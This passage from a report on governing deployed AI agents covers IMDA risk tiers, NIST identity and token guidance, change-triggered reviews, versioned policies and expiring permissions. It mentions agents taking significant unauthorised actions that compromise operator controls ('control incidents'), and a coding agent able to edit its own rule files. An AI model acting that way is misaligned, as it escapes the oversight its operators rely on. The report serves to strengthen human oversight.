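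A company could reassess an agent's risk whenever an update changes any of IMDA's risk factors. These include whether the agent can write as well as read, whether it reaches outside systems, whether its actions are reversible, and whether another company operates it. IMDA itself advises returning to the risk assessment when monitoring reveals an anomaly.

One of the framework's examples is Dayos, an automation company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of requests without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent may not touch the remaining 10%, which includes changes to production systems. Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a sample of the requests the agent resolved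 alone.

An error in one of those requests could last for months under yearly policy reviews, whereas the audit gives Dayos a chance to find it within two weeks. The audit examines the agent's decisions, but somebody also has to check whether each type of request is still in the right group. Dayos automates password resets and access requests because it considers them fully reversible. But if the agent grants access by mistake, the recipient may read a file before an engineer withdraws that access. Dayos plans to reassess whether the agent could take on some of the riskiest work as safeguards improve. A new model or a new kind of attack could also be a reason to take work away from the agent.

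### NIST's initiative

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began by asking companies what they needed. It launched its programme on 17 February 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme supports standards written by industry, encourages open protocols for agents, and funds research on agent security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the resulting guidelines as voluntary.

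At first, the initiative asked deployers only for information. NIST requested comments on agent security by 9 March and on agent identity by 2 April. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), asked how agents differ from other software and how a company might identify them. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions to take part early, before the standards influence procurement requirements and supervision. Voluntary guidance could become hard to avoid if a large customer or regulator starts asking for it.

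*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats. Respondents also thought established security principles still applied but needed adapting, and they wanted guidance on implementation from the government, among other things.

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* advised companies, as OpenAI's guide does, to give agents their own identities and narrow credentials that expire. It adds that companies often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A safer kind of token works only if the sender proves that it holds a secret key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens. Six weeks later, Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second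 post in the series that *Back to the Future* began. NIST also plans an online resource hub and fuller publications on agent identity. Companies deploying agents today have useful advice on credentials but cannot wait for a finished standard.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. It counts an event as a control incident if an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures. A written policy therefore helps decide whether an incident has happened, even if no software enforces it, and an outdated one makes that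 harder to judge. For example, if the policy still describes an agent as read-only after an engineer deliberately gave it permission to write, people may disagree about whether its first change to a record was a breach.

The October document refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order signed on 29 September directed US agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The NIST centre behind the initiative has changed its name to match. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the order creates a terminology problem for companies' governance programmes but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged. Some companies may have to correct the names in their policies, although the order did not change what any agent can do.

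### Reviews triggered by a change

OpenAI tells companies to reassess an agent when it gains new tools, access to data, autonomy or a new execution environment. A new model version or a change to the agent's instructions should also prompt a reassessment, though OpenAI's list omits both.

The company also has to detect changes, and a gateway can do this for connectors. When the owner approves a connector, the gateway saves a list of its functions. Each time the agent connects, the gateway compares the current list with the saved one. If there is a new function for replying to customers, the gateway blocks calls to it and sends the owner a review request. The agent can keep reading tickets in the meantime.

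A saved list of functions does not help when the model changes, because the functions stay the same. The company can keep the old model for a while, if the provider allows it, and give both versions the same 200 past refund requests. Each model should handle every request several times, since its answers can vary between runs. A reviewer then reads the cases where the two models' decisions differ.

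Some changes to an agent are too gradual to trigger a review. Its notes grow a little every day, and no single note looks significant. Small prompt edits can also add up to a large change in how the agent behaves, even if each was too minor for a full review. Companies therefore still need scheduled reviews, in which someone reads a sample of the agent's notes and recent decisions and checks whether the policy still describes what the agent does.

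### Policies kept as versioned code

A company can store its enforced rules in the kind of system programmers use for code, which records every edit, its author and its reason. In the refund example from the discussion of OpenAI's guide, a second person has to approve refunds above €250. If someone proposes raising the limit to €400, the system can apply both limits to last month's 1,000 refunds and report, say, that the number needing approval would fall from 180 to 60. The head of finance sees that figure before deciding. If she accepts the change, the rules become version 8, and every later log entry includes that version number.

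An investigator can then tell which rule applied on a particular day. This is hard when people overwrite the policy document or an engineer edits the prompt directly in the running agent.

The same system makes it easier to weaken a rule. Someone could raise the limit to €2,500 to clear a backlog and forget to lower it. The edit adds a single zero, and a hurried reviewer may approve it along with 40 harmless lines. A report showing how many refunds would no longer be checked makes the effect harder to miss, provided someone reads it.

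Companies can make a rule slower to weaken than to tighten. For example, one authorised person could lower an agent's payment limit immediately during an incident, while raising it would require two people and a week's notice. A temporary increase could end automatically. Somebody should review an emergency limit within a few days, because a lower limit may make customers wait longer for money they are owed.

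A coding agent often has permission to edit everything in a project, so the company has to keep the rule files somewhere the agent cannot change them. If the company stores the written policy beside those files, a reviewer can check that the rules match the policy whenever either changes.

### Permissions that expire unless renewed

Employees usually lose access when they change teams or leave the company. *The Day One Permissions Nobody Revoked on Day Ninety* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that agents do neither, so access someone granted for a trial is still there three months later, and each new tool or model upgrade increases the harm the agent could do with it. The post is on a personal blog and gives no figures, but the PocketOS token fits its description.

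If a permission expires after 90 days, somebody has to give a reason for keeping it. OpenAI prefers time-limited grants to permanent ones. But a company with 200 permissions that expire every 90 days would have about 811 renewals a year, or 16 a week, which would take 68 hours a year at five minutes each. The approval fatigue that NIST warns about could affect renewals too.

The company can reduce the number of renewal requests by letting unused permissions lapse automatically. For the rest, the request should show when the agent last used the permission and what for. Expiry can also stop legitimate work. If a payroll agent's access ends the night before payday, employees may not get their wages on time, so the owner needs a warning well in advance and a second person who can renew the access.

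A fixed period still follows the calendar, so the company could also tie a permission to the agent's configuration. If the owner granted refund access to version 14 of the billing agent, version 15 would start with permission only to read invoices, and would regain refund access after passing the tests. An agent that switched to a new model would then lose its riskier permissions that day, instead of keeping them until the 90 days ran out.

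### The case for stable rules

All these remedies make rules easier to change, which can make it harder for people to keep track of them. An employee who learned that refunds above €250 need approval may still be telling customers so after the limit has changed twice. An auditor who samples a year of refunds has to judge them against several versions of the rule. A supplier who wants to challenge a ranking needs to know which criteria applied, and may prepare a complaint about criteria the company has already replaced.

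Frequent changes can also hide a gradual loss of protection. If a company raises a €250 spending limit by 20% every quarter, the limit reaches about €518 after a year. Each increase may look reasonable beside the previous limit, but a yearly review that compares the current rules with those of a year earlier would show that the limit has more than doubled.

These are good reasons to keep most of the written policy stable, but they don't justify leaving an agent's permissions alone for a year. The policy can require a second person to approve large refunds, and specify who sets the limit and how a customer can appeal. The current limit, the approved connectors and the model version can go in a separate schedule that changes more often and records the date and approver of each edit. Employees can then learn the principles from the policy and look up the current details in the schedule.

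The gateway can hold a connector's new function without a policy change. If the policy already bars the support agent from writing to customers without approval, the gateway is applying that rule to a new way of writing to them. The company needs to change the policy only if it decides to let the agent use the function.
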